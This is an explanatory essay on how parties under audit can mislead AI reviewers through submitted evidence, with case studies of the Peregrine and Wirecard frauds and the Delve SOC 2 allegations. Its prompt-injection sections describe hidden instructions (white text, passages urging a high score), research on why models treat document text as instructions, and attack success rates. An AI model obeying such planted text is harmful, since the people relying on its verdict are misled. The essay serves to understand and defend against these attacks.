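# How an audited party can mislead AI reviewers through the evidence it supplies

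## Why evidence from the party under review is a weak point

Audits, inspections and peer reviews judge somebody's work or conduct, and most of the evidence they use comes from the person or company under review. Auditors have long worked around this weakness. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have recently taken over much of the work of reading this material.

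Suppose a software company wants a contract with a hospital. The hospital needs to know whether the company is solvent and protects patient data, so it asks for documents. The company sends a bank letter stating its account balance, a year of invoices, logs of who opened which patient records, its security incident reports, and a few pages from management describing how it trains staff. The hospital gives these documents and a list of criteria to a language model, which returns a score and a page of reasons. A manager reads the page and perhaps opens two or three of the documents.

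The company here is the *party under review*, meaning the person, company or AI model whose work, claims or conduct somebody is judging. The model is the *AI reviewer*, whether it gives a verdict alone or helps a person reach one. Everything in the folder is *submitted evidence*, meaning anything the reviewer reads that the party under review wrote, chose, generated or could alter. The bank letter counts, even though a bank wrote it, because it came through the company. If the hospital wrote to the bank and the bank replied directly, the reply would be a *confirmation*. The pages on staff training are a *company statement* because the folder contains no other evidence about training, so the hospital takes them on the company's word.

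### Why reviewers rely on the folder anyway

Under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, evidence from inside the company is less reliable than evidence from a knowledgeable independent source. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is also more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Under the same standard, questioning the company's staff is never enough by itself to support an important conclusion.

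A hospital has few outsiders to ask if it follows this ranking to its limit and ignores the folder. The bank knows the company's balance, and customers know which invoices they paid, but nobody outside the company saw who opened a patient's record at three in the morning. The only trace is in a log that the company keeps. According to the PCAOB, auditors typically use confirmation where a third party that does business with the company can supply reliable evidence. That covers the bank and the customers but not the logs. Even an outsider who knows the answer may take weeks to give it, or may owe the company confidentiality and stay silent without its consent.

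The standard therefore requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of what the company produces, though an auditor "is not expected to be an expert in document authentication". A newer paragraph, in force for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, covers documents like the bank letter, which the company received from someone else and passes on in electronic form. The auditor has to find out where the file came from and what the company did to it, and then test either the file for changes or the company's controls over such files.

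The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) softened the testing half of that duty. The regulator will not fault an auditor for skipping the separate test after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the file unreliable. This seems sensible for a routine purchase order, but it means that a file can be accepted as evidence based on the auditor's general understanding of the company, much of which came from the company itself.

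### Four ways to shape the evidence

The most direct method is forgery. The company changes a figure in the bank letter, or rewrites the log lines that show an employee browsing a neighbour's records. This fools a human reader about as well as it fools a model, because a competent forgery looks genuine and the proof that it is false is held elsewhere, which for the letter means at the bank.

A company can mislead a reviewer without any false documents by choosing which genuine ones to supply. Suppose the company wrote fourteen incident reports last year and puts nine in the folder. All nine are genuine, and a human reader who does not know about the other five will accept them as readily as a model would. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) analyses when a decision-maker can rely on people who have a stake in the decision and who can withhold facts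 but cannot fake them. A decision-maker who knows which facts matter, knows what the interested party wants and reasons strategically may need no second source. The intuition is that such a reader treats a gap as bad news, so the party gains little by hiding things. A reader without that knowledge can be misled, and adding more interested parties does not generally help unless their interests are sufficiently opposed or the reader is trying to advance their welfare. The hospital has one folder from one company, and no rival with a reason to produce the missing five reports. Whether the reviewer notices the gap then depends on knowing that incident reports carry serial numbers, or that a firm of this size normally has more than nine.

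Slanting changes the wording of the evidence but leaves the documents genuine and the set complete. For example, a company might describe an outage that exposed records as "a brief service event". Companies have long done this for human readers, and there is good evidence that they adjust it when the reader is a machine. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied US companies' filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, using bulk automated downloads as a measure of how many machines read each company's filings. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in financial writing, and trading firms built it into their software. Only after that did companies that expected many machine readers begin avoiding the words on the list. They made no such change for the words in an older Harvard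 dictionary that human readers had known for years.

That contrast makes the finding persuasive, since a general drift towards cheerful prose would have reduced both sets of words. In the journal version, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) treated the 2018 arrival of BERT, an early language model, as another such event and found further support for the link between machine readers and less negative wording. Counting words from a list is much cruder than what current models do, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them, but the incentive to adjust wording for machine readers does.

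The remaining method is to place instructions in the evidence. For example, the company adds a passage to an incident report telling the AI reviewer to disregard the criteria or give a high score. This is *prompt injection*, which means placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. If software reads the passage but people do not see it, as with white text on a white page, it is a *hidden instruction*. Some researchers have already tried this in scientific papers. Of the four methods, this is the only one that depends on the reader being a model. A hospital manager who found such a passage would not obey it and would probably end the talks.

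### How a document becomes an instruction

An AI reviewer can follow instructions in a document it is supposed to assess because of how it receives the task.

Someone at the hospital writes the task, which sets out the criteria, the scoring scale and the form the verdict should take. Ordinary software then extracts the text from each file in the folder and joins it to the task, usually with markers that label where each part came from. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation, and the tokens it adds form the verdict. The model has no separate inputs for instructions and for the material under review. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*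 (December 2025) that inside the model there is only ever the "next token".

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence itself told the model to do something else, and the model did that instead, even when the request included a long warning about such tricks. The programmer Simon Willison wrote up the examples the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and proposed the term by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, a visitor types database code into a website's form, and the website pastes it into a command that the database then runs. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text can never run as code.

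Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but a variant of GPT-3 accepted instructions and input as separate fields, and the same attack worked on it. By April 2023 he had concluded that truly separating instructions from input was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C goes further and argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. On this view, a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that outsiders can always manipulate into misusing its powers, and designers should limit what it can do.

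The markers give developers a partial defence. Developers train models to give the operator's text more authority than the user's, and to treat text from documents and web pages as information only. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models actually keep track of the markers. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five markers in turn, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the differences that the markers made to that activity.

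They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. With the correct labels, passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as the user's words. The model was relying on how the text sounded, and the labels had little effect.

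The same measure predicted real failures. In 1,000 attempts to make AI agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where the planted text confused the model least about its source and 70% where it confused the model most. This suggests that if a paragraph in an incident report sounds like the hospital's own criteria, an AI reviewer may give it some of the same authority, regardless of how the paragraph is marked.

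### Direct and indirect injection

In Goodside's examples, the person typing to the model was also the attacker, so the injections were direct. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described indirect injection, in which an attacker without direct access to the model leaves text where the model will later find it. They tried it on the chat assistant in Microsoft's browser, which could read the page a user had open. Instructions on the page influenced the assistant even when the user couldn't see them. The researchers also warned that planted text could make a model summarise a document wrongly or leave out particular facts, which is close to what a party under review would want.

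The party under review can normally attack an AI reviewer only indirectly, through the evidence it supplies. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers submitting a paper cannot control what a reviewer types into a model, but they control every character of the manuscript. Models also resist indirect attacks less well than direct ones. In OpenAI's August 2026 figures for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with an average of 3.77% of indirect ones (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*).

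Models are quickly getting better at resisting attacks. The Decoder reported in 2026 that no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in the company's own software. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the previous version. Earlier that year, 464 people launched more than 272,000 indirect attacks on 13 leading models in a public competition run by Gray Swan. Every model failed at least some of the time, according to Dziemian (2026) in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*.

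Such rates come from tests on agents, so they don't measure the odds that a doctored folder gets through. They do show that the risk per attempt is small but above zero, which matters a good deal if a failed attempt has no consequences for the company.

Counts of real incidents do not show how common the problem is. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, put prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks from language models, for the third year running. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few clear cases reach the public databases. That may be right, but the count would be just as low if few people tried, or if successful attempts went unnoticed. The last possibility is plausible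 in a review, because a score of eight that should have been a five looks like any other eight, whereas stolen data may turn up somewhere.

### What changes when the reader is a model

The manager and the model may not be reading the same document, because a file can contain white text, comments and metadata that a person may not see but software extracts with everything else. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that a funding agency reduce each application to the text a person would see before the model reads it, and keep a record of anything suspicious. This should remove most hidden instructions. It cannot remove an instruction printed visibly on page 40, which will go unnoticed if nobody reads that far, and it does not correct slanted wording.

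Many reviewers now also rely on the same few models. Two human auditors have different habits and suspicions, so a phrase that reassures one may alert the other. If the hospital and an insurer both use the same model, their two favourable verdicts are closer to one verdict than to two independent ones. A shared model is also easier to study, as the Loughran and McDonald word list was, and a company with access to a copy can test its evidence on the model before submitting it. Bicakci would therefore keep the model and its scoring criteria secret from applicants.

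People hand the reading to models because there is so much of it. CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, received 5,014 complete submissions for 2025, 24% more than the year before, and Zhu and colleagues cite a medical journal whose editor has to approach as many as 45 people to get enough reviews. Volume partly helps a reviewer worried about doctored evidence, because a forger has to keep thousands of documents consistent with one another if software compares every invoice with every payment. A person would check only a sample of the invoices. The PCAOB allows auditors to test all the items in an account where they can automate the test effectively.

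But testing every item in the folder does not show what was left out of it, and under the same standard, more evidence of one type cannot make up for its poor quality. The manager also cannot redo the work. If the model has read 40,000 log entries and reports nothing unusual, the manager can check a few dozen and must trust the report for the rest.

### True evidence and sound judgement

Suppose the hospital's model gives the company a high score that is wrong. The balance in the bank letter may have been false, even though the model reasoned correctly from it. Or every document may have been accurate, but the model followed a planted instruction or was swayed by a reassuring description of an outage. False evidence and poor judgment of evidence are separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. Confirming the balance with the bank would expose the false figure but would not protect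 the model from the planted instruction, and a model that resisted every injection would still accept a well-made forgery.

Forgery undermines the truth of the evidence, while planted instructions undermine the reviewer's judgement of it. Selection is also a problem of truth if "true" includes "complete". A party that supplies only nine of the year's fourteen reports gives a false account of the year, even if all nine are genuine. Slanting is harder to classify. If every sentence is accurate, the reviewer has to discount the tone, but a description of a data leak can be so soft that it is untrue.

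An audited party can easily offer proof that a review ran as announced as if it also proved that the evidence was honest. Bicakci's proposal has the model run in *sealed hardware*, a protected part of a processor whose contents its operator cannot read. The hardware issues a signed proof of exactly which program it is running, called a *hardware attestation*. An outsider could then check that the agency used the model and criteria it had announced, on the application as submitted. Bicakci notes that this does not show that the model decided well. It also does not show that the application was honest, since a forged bank letter would go through the whole process unaltered and the proof would still be valid.

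## Forged bank evidence: Peregrine Financial and Wirecard

An auditor who doubts a bank letter can ask the bank. For years, the auditors of Peregrine Financial Group, a US futures broker, instead sent their questions to a post office box that the chief executive controlled. The auditors of Wirecard, a German payments company, sent theirs to a trustee that managed accounts for Wirecard. Each fraud collapsed within days once somebody asked the right people at the bank.

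### Why auditors write to banks and customers

US auditors began routinely writing to outsiders after a fraud came to light in December 1938 at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company. Its president, Philip Musica, was a convicted swindler using the name F. Donald Coster. He and his brothers had invented a trade in crude drugs and produced the paperwork for it. About $19 million of the company's $87 million in reported assets did not exist. Price Waterhouse, the auditor, had checked the documents but had not written to the supposed customers or inspected the supposed stock. The professional rules of the time did not require it to do either. In 1939 the American accountants' institute made both checks a normal part of an audit.

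Auditors can also confirm a client's cash directly with its bank. The client authorises the bank to answer, and the auditor posts it a form. A bank officer fills in or checks the balance, signs the form and returns it to the auditor. This is better evidence than the client's copy of a bank statement only if the form reaches the bank and the bank's own reply reaches the auditor. The procedure is vulnerable because the client often supplies the bank's address.

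### Peregrine and the post office box

US law required Peregrine to keep the money customers deposited to back their trades separate from its own. Russell Wasendorf, the founder and sole owner, reported that one account at U.S. Bank eventually held more than $200 million of customers' money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, later sued the bank over its handling of the account. According to the CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), the account's actual balance averaged about $15.7 million from May 2005 onwards. Wasendorf had taken more than $215 million and defrauded over 24,000 customers. In a signed statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*, he wrote that the forgeries had started nearly 20 years earlier.

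He made the bank statements with Photoshop and inkjet printers, but statements alone would not have been enough. Peregrine also answered to the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body. The NFA's president, Daniel Roth, told a Senate committee that the forgeries included deposit tickets, cashier's checks, receipts and print-outs of online balances (*Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*, 2012). Peregrine's ledgers and reconciliations drew on these forged records, so they were false too, and a reviewer who compared the ledgers with the bank statements would have found that they agreed.

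Wasendorf also had to keep others away from the real figures. He ordered that the bank's statements come directly to him, according to Brian Fox (2012), the founder of an electronic confirmation service. The CFTC alleged that U.S. Bank agreed to discuss the account with no one at Peregrine except Wasendorf and his personal assistant. A note in the bank's computer system read "no account balance confirmations authorized on acct".

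He rented a post office box in Cedar Falls, Iowa, to receive the auditors' letters, and passed it off as the bank's address. In 2010 and 2011 the NFA mailed its requests to the box number printed on what it believed was a letter from the bank. Roth said this had not looked odd, because banks often use such boxes to handle the volume of paperwork.

Peregrine's outside auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, worked alone and relied on Peregrine's accounting staff to prepare the request and identify the recipient. They gave her the form and an envelope, and she posted the form to Wasendorf's post office box. He forged a bank employee's signature and sent it back. In August 2013 the CFTC (2013) permanently barred her from practising before it. It found, among other failures, that her testing had missed that Wasendorf alone controlled the account. Peregrine had two separate reviewers, but both took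 the bank's address from Peregrine, so the second check added almost nothing to the first.

In May 2011 the scheme nearly failed. An NFA form reached a real employee of the bank, who returned it with the true balance of $7.1 million and, according to the CFTC, gave Wasendorf a copy. Wasendorf then made another version showing $218,650,550 and sent it to the NFA, which now had two conflicting replies about the same account.

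The NFA later hired Berkeley Research Group to find out what had gone wrong in its audits. The brokerage blog RCM Alternatives summarises the findings in *PFGBest Update* (2013). The junior auditor who handled the reply accepted the "corrected" copy without question and assumed that a supervisor would deal with it. The supervisor did not compare the bank's figure with Peregrine's documents. Of the 23 NFA staff who audited Peregrine between 1995 and 2012, 18 had come straight from college, and auditors told Berkeley that the working environment did not encourage junior staff to ask questions.

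The fraud was exposed after the NFA stopped confirming Peregrine's bank balances by post. During an audit that began in June 2012, the NFA told Peregrine that it would use a web-based service instead, which required Peregrine's authorisation but not a postal address from Peregrine. Wasendorf gave the authorisation on Sunday 8 July and attempted suicide the next day. The NFA then told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put the manager on a conference call. Peregrine had reported about $380 million in customer money, just over half of it at U.S. Bank, but the manager said that the account held about $5 million.

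The new system led to the crisis, but the number came from a telephone call. Prosecutors charged Wasendorf with causing 31 false reports to be sent to the CFTC, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Peregrine Financial Group CEO Indicted On 31 Counts Of Making False Statements* (2012). He pleaded guilty in September 2012, and in January 2013 a judge gave him the maximum sentence of 50 years, as Investment Executive reported.

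The NFA's chairman took credit for stopping the fraud. RCM Alternatives was unimpressed, because Berkeley had learned from an NFA director that the push for electronic confirmation came from outside the NFA. After 2008, Bank of America had told auditors it would no longer accept paper requests. Electronic confirmation could therefore have exposed Wasendorf some years before anyone used it on his account.

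### Wirecard and the trustee's letters

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants. It joined Germany's main share index in September 2018, when investors valued it at €24.6 billion, according to Fortune (2020). Most of its reported profit came from business done through three outside companies. These partners supposedly handled payments for customers Wirecard referred to them, kept a commission and owed Wirecard the rest. They paid little of this into Wirecard's own accounts. Most of it supposedly went into accounts managed by a trustee, as security in case the partners suffered losses. Wirecard eventually reported €1.9 billion in these accounts.

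After the *Financial Times* questioned whether this business was real, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG in October 2019 to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) shows how little evidence there was for the cash. Every quarter the trustee issued a letter with a single balance for each Wirecard company and no list of payments. Wirecard's accountants adjusted the books to match that balance in one entry. KPMG found no discrepancies between the books and the balances that the trustee had confirmed to EY, Wirecard's auditor, which is unsurprising because both sets of figures came from the trustee.

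KPMG considered statements or confirmations from the bank itself "absolutely necessary" and got none for 2016 to 2018. The trustee had ended its contract in late 2019 and, according to Wirecard, no longer answered enquiries. For 2016 to 2018, KPMG could trace €85 million that the partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank, but it had only the trustee's letters for roughly €1 billion more. It also received no evidence that anyone at Wirecard had assessed the trustee's finances or reliability.

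EY had signed off Wirecard's financial statements for those three years. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not asked the Singapore bank OCBC directly about the accounts, and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. Getting letters from an outside party resembles the procedure that auditors adopted after McKesson & Robbins, but EY's letters came from the trustee, not from the bank that supposedly held the money.

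By the time KPMG investigated, a law firm in Asia had taken over as trustee, and the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI). In March 2020, both banks appeared to confirm to EY by letter that the funds belonged to Wirecard companies, and EY passed scans of the letters to KPMG. KPMG wanted the responsible department at each bank to reply to it directly. This had not happened when KPMG reported in late April, and the explanation given was the coronavirus pandemic. KPMG therefore would not vouch for the letters. It could neither confirm nor rule out the existence of the partner business's revenue for 2016 to 2018.

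Wirecard interpreted the KPMG report favorably. Its *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), published on 3 May, stated that the revenue had been verified to the level required for an annual audit. It listed balance confirmations from the partners and trustees among the supporting documents.

Some documents were forged during the investigation. KPMG had asked to see the authorisation for a €50 million payment from one of the trustee accounts. According to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022), Wirecard's former head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, admitted forging documents connected with that payment, and these documents then went to KPMG and EY. He denied taking part in the wider fraud.

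On 15 June 2020 EY asked BPI whether its certificate was real. The bank's chief executive later said it was "very clear it was spurious", according to BusinessWorld's *Very clear Wirecard deposit certificate was 'spurious', BPI CEO says*. BDO Unibank's chief executive said a rogue employee had falsified documents and forged officers' signatures, and that Wirecard had never been a depositor. A week after EY's question, Wirecard announced that the money probably did not exist, according to DW's *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines*. The company filed for insolvency that month.

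EY said at the time that it had faced an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world. In 2023, Germany's audit oversight body, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022. He maintains that his colleague Jan Marsalek, still a fugitive, deceived him, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026). In September 2026 the judges said his claim to be a victim was baseless, the Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reported. They plan to give their verdict on 14 January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings.

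### What the standards require

The rules on confirmation now address some of these weaknesses. The PCAOB's current standard, AS 2310, applies to US audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The previous standard included a presumption that auditors would confirm money owed by customers, and AS 2310 extends it to cash in the bank. It also requires the auditor to control the process, including choosing the items to confirm, sending the requests and receiving the replies. Instead of requesting confirmation of cash, the auditor can look directly at the outside party's records, for example through read-only access to the bank's system.

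AS 1105 ranks evidence partly by its source. The trustee's letters are weaker on that test than they first appear, given what the trustee knew and who had hired it.

Most countries outside the US base their auditing rules on those of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. The board's confirmation standard, ISA 505, requires auditors to make sure requests are properly addressed, and its guidance suggests testing some or all of the addresses before sending the requests. In October 2022 the board published a draft revision of ISA 500, its main standard on audit evidence. It later merged this work into a larger project on evidence and how auditors respond to risk, so audits in 2026 still follow the existing text.

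Like AS 1105, the international standards do not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, partly because of the cost. *Auditing in the age of AI fakes*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Accounting Today, argues that audits would become unworkable if every digital file needed forensic tests. It recommends reserving close scrutiny for areas where one false document could do great damage, such as bank statements and confirmations that pass through management.

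Auditors also have less to examine than they used to. KPMG worked almost entirely from electronic copies and said it could not verify their authenticity. A scan has no ink or watermark to check, and an auditor may have no genuine letter from the same bank to compare it with.

Even perfect authentication could show only that a letter came from a bank branch, not that the bank held the money, which is what an auditor cares about. The chief executive of BPI found it obvious that the certificate was false, but he also knew that Wirecard was not a client.

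### Would a better reader have caught them?

If a capable AI reviewer had read every document in both cases, it might well have raised the alarm at Peregrine in 2011. Software that compared every reply with every reported balance would almost certainly have noticed two replies about the same account that differed by $211 million. Berkeley's review found other warning signs. Peregrine had lost more than $12 million between 2000 and 2011, Wasendorf had put in over $69 million of his own money, and the interest records looked highly suspect.

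But the mismatch existed only because a bank employee had filled in a form truthfully. In 2010 the NFA had a forged reply showing about $207 million and no true reply to compare it with. Even in 2011, a reviewer with two contradictory forms would have had to call the bank to find out which was right.

Wirecard shows more clearly than Peregrine that supplied evidence can mislead even a careful reviewer. KPMG investigated the company for almost six months. Near the end it received more than 200 million transaction records from December 2019 and compared them with the partners' statements for that month. The differences ranged from zero to 0.017%. KPMG warned that this was an interim result and that it had not yet matched the transactions to payments into the trustee accounts, but it reported no significant doubts about the authenticity of the data. Two months later Wirecard admitted that half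 of its stated revenue did not exist, according to The Irish Times. An AI reviewer could have made the same comparison faster, but it would have learned no more from the close match than KPMG did.

KPMG also noticed that balances in one bank's letter were €1,000 lower than the account statements implied. The explanation given was that the trustee had paid in €1,000 of its own money to open each account, and the bank had left this out because it did not belong to Wirecard. This accounted for the difference, but the balances themselves were fictitious.

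KPMG noticed that evidence from the bank was missing and rightly refused to accept the trustee's letters in its place. It reported that it could not reach a conclusion. An AI reviewer could do the same if its instructions allow it to withhold a verdict. A model that must score every folder out of ten has no obvious way to report that the only document that matters is missing.

Automated reading is much more useful when the figures come from the bank. After the Peregrine fraud, the NFA proposed that brokers give their regulators read-only online access to the accounts holding customer money. It also planned to collect daily balances from the banks and other firms holding the money, and to use software to compare them with the brokers' reports and flag any material difference. The software doesn't have to detect forgeries, because the balances it checks the reports against come from outside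 the broker.

### Where confirmation fails

A bank employee may be involved in the fraud. When KPMG's investigators visited the Philippine banks on 4 March 2020, an employee at one branch falsely told them that the balances were held there on Wirecard's behalf. Inquirer Business' *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims* reports that BPI later said a very junior officer, with the rank of assistant manager, appeared to have had a hand in its false certificate. KPMG insisted on a reply from the department responsible for such enquiries. This is a useful safeguard because a dishonest branch employee can sign a letter but cannot easily make the bank's central records agree with it. If senior staff were involved, no confirmation from the bank would be reliable, and the auditor would need a second outside source, such as the banks that supposedly sent the money.

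The client can also obstruct the process without forging anything, by delaying or refusing permission for the bank to answer. A refusal is informative, but it does not tell the auditor the balance. Even a truthful reply may give the balance on only one date, and the company could have borrowed the money for that day. The Philippine bank statements that KPMG received named only the trustee as account holder, so even genuine ones would not have shown whose money it was.

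Generative models are also making bank replies easier to forge. According to Jogani's *Audit in an AI World*, a model can copy a bank's stationery from a single scanned example and produce transactions that add up to an invented balance. Jogani works for Thomson Reuters, which sells an electronic confirmation service, and concludes that auditors need one, but the point that paper and email replies are vulnerable to forgery is still fair. Wasendorf kept up his fraud for two decades with a rented post office box and some skill with Photoshop. A forger today needs less skill but still has to intercept or redirect the auditor's correspondence with the bank.

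Auditors can't use outside confirmation to check facts that no outsider knows, such as whether a company's staff tested the backups. The evidence for such facts may be a page that software generated from the company's own records.

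## Mass-produced compliance evidence: the Delve allegations

Customers who want to know whether a software company backs up its data often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant tests the company's security. In March 2026, a former client of Delve, a US start-up that helped companies obtain these reports, accused it of fraud. Writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), the client alleged in *Delve* that the start-up gave its clients invented evidence and wrote the accountants' conclusions for them. Delve denies the allegations, and no court, regulator or professional body appears to have ruled on them.

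### What a SOC 2 report contains

System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports date from 2011 and follow standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). They cover companies that handle other companies' data, such as cloud providers and payroll processors. Their customers want to know whether the *controls* over that data, such as limits on who can open a file, are well designed and work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), a SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the controls on a single date, and a Type II report includes tests of whether they worked over a period of months.

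Only a certified public accountant can issue the report, but the audited company writes much of it. DeepDelver mainly accuses Delve of writing the accountant's parts as well.

| Part of the report | Who should write it | Who wrote it for Delve's clients, as DeepDelver alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Overall opinion | Auditor | Delve, from a template |
| Signed statement that the report is accurate | Company | Delve's template, with the client's signature |
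| Description of the company's systems | Company | Delve's template, with a few paragraphs and two diagrams from the client |
| List of controls | Company, often with an adviser | Delve |
| Tests of each control and their results | Auditor | Delve |

Buyers often require a SOC 2 report in their contracts and use it in place of their own inspection. The report is not a certification, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026). It can contain failed tests, so a buyer has to read it to learn what the auditor found. In DeepDelver's experience, quite a few large customers never looked at the report. Companies that relied on a flawed report may bear the liability, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

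### What DeepDelver alleged

Delve's platform gave clients a series of forms to complete, and DeepDelver alleges that most of the company-wide ones were already filled in. The pre-filled material included minutes of a board meeting, ten business risks and responses to three imaginary security incidents. DeepDelver's company accepted minutes for a meeting it had never held. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve produced identical records of training, background checks and secure laptops for employees of the company who had done none of the required tasks.

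DeepDelver has a stake in the matter. By this account, the company knew that its policies described protections it did not have, and kept quiet while it used them to win business. It lost a number of deals when some buyers asked for the documents behind the claims, such as the report of a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) that had never taken place.

The evidence about other clients comes from a leak. In December 2025, an anonymous email told several hundred Delve clients that a Google spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public. DeepDelver and people at other client companies reviewed 575 of the linked files, including 494 draft SOC 2 reports. Some clients had not yet submitted a signature, a business description or a network diagram, but DeepDelver alleges that their drafts already contained the auditor's opinion, the tests and the results.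 Some spreadsheet rows had "sdf" or "g" instead of a company name, and these had also been turned into draft reports.

DeepDelver also reports that the same sentence about laptop security appears in 493 of the 494 drafts, and the same ungrammatical sentence in 492. Shared sentences alone do not prove that 493 whole reports were nearly identical. DeepDelver does allege that everything except a few client details came from a template, but it bases that claim on other comparisons.

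The test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II drafts recorded that the auditor could not test certain controls because the events that trigger them had not happened. Each draft reported no security incidents, no significant changes to key staff and no lost customers. Any of these is plausible for one small company over three months. But if each company independently had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion. Even at 99% each, it would be only about 7%.

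### Delve's reply

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says that it does not issue audit reports. It says it provides a draft for the client to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final version. Delve considers overlap between reports normal because, it says, most compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on published standards. It also says that its report templates come from the auditors, and it describes the board minutes and policies as starting points that clients were responsible for correcting.

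In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, later apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered free repeat audits, dropped some audit firms and halted any automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik still denied the accusations, saying that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen the spreadsheet and used it for a smear campaign of fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots.

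The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve co-founder Selin Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Outsiders can infer little from the removal about whether the allegations are true.

Standard templates explain a good deal of the shared wording, since two small companies that use the same cloud provider could truthfully list the same controls in the same words. It is much less clear why a template would contain test results for a client that had not yet supplied its details. Delve says the drafts were not final, so the dispute is about whether auditors did any real work before signing. DeepDelver alleges that the published reports matched the drafts word for word apart from the auditor's signature, though an honest auditor could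 also leave an accurate draft unchanged. DeepDelver also alleges that every Type II report from Delve's usual auditor recorded a successful test of daily backups, and that DeepDelver's own company did not make daily backups.

DeepDelver chose what to publish, so the charge of cherry-picking deserves to be taken seriously. It applies better to the screenshots than to the counts, because DeepDelver posted the leaked reports for others to search and Kaushik accepts that the spreadsheet was Delve's. If an attacker did take the spreadsheet, how they got it doesn't change what the drafts contained. The leak is a limited sample, since the spreadsheet tracked audits by one firm and Delve claims more than 1,700 customers.

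### Reading one report and comparing hundreds

The similarity was hard to see even with two reports side by side, because a larger logo or a longer company name shifted the text throughout the document. DeepDelver instead extracted the text and searched all the files for the same sentences. The searches also showed that the wording changed across reports at about the same time. For example, drafts made from early August 2025 onwards included a "The" that had been missing from one sentence in earlier drafts.

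Some of this could be found without the leak, on the public "trust pages" that Delve hosted for clients to display their security measures. DeepDelver compared 322 of these pages and found the same 51 controls on all but one. Delve's explanation is most convincing here, since a fixed set of controls would produce identical lists. The more serious allegation is that clients could publish the full list, marked as complete, before they had done any work.

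An auditor can do real work on one client and still miss that the same material appears across many clients. The audit firm Prescient Assurance wrote its own tests for one Delve client, the software company Lovable. DeepDelver alleges that Prescient's report still included Delve's standard description of the client's systems and referred to the same board minutes that other clients received. DeepDelver suspects that Delve misled Prescient.

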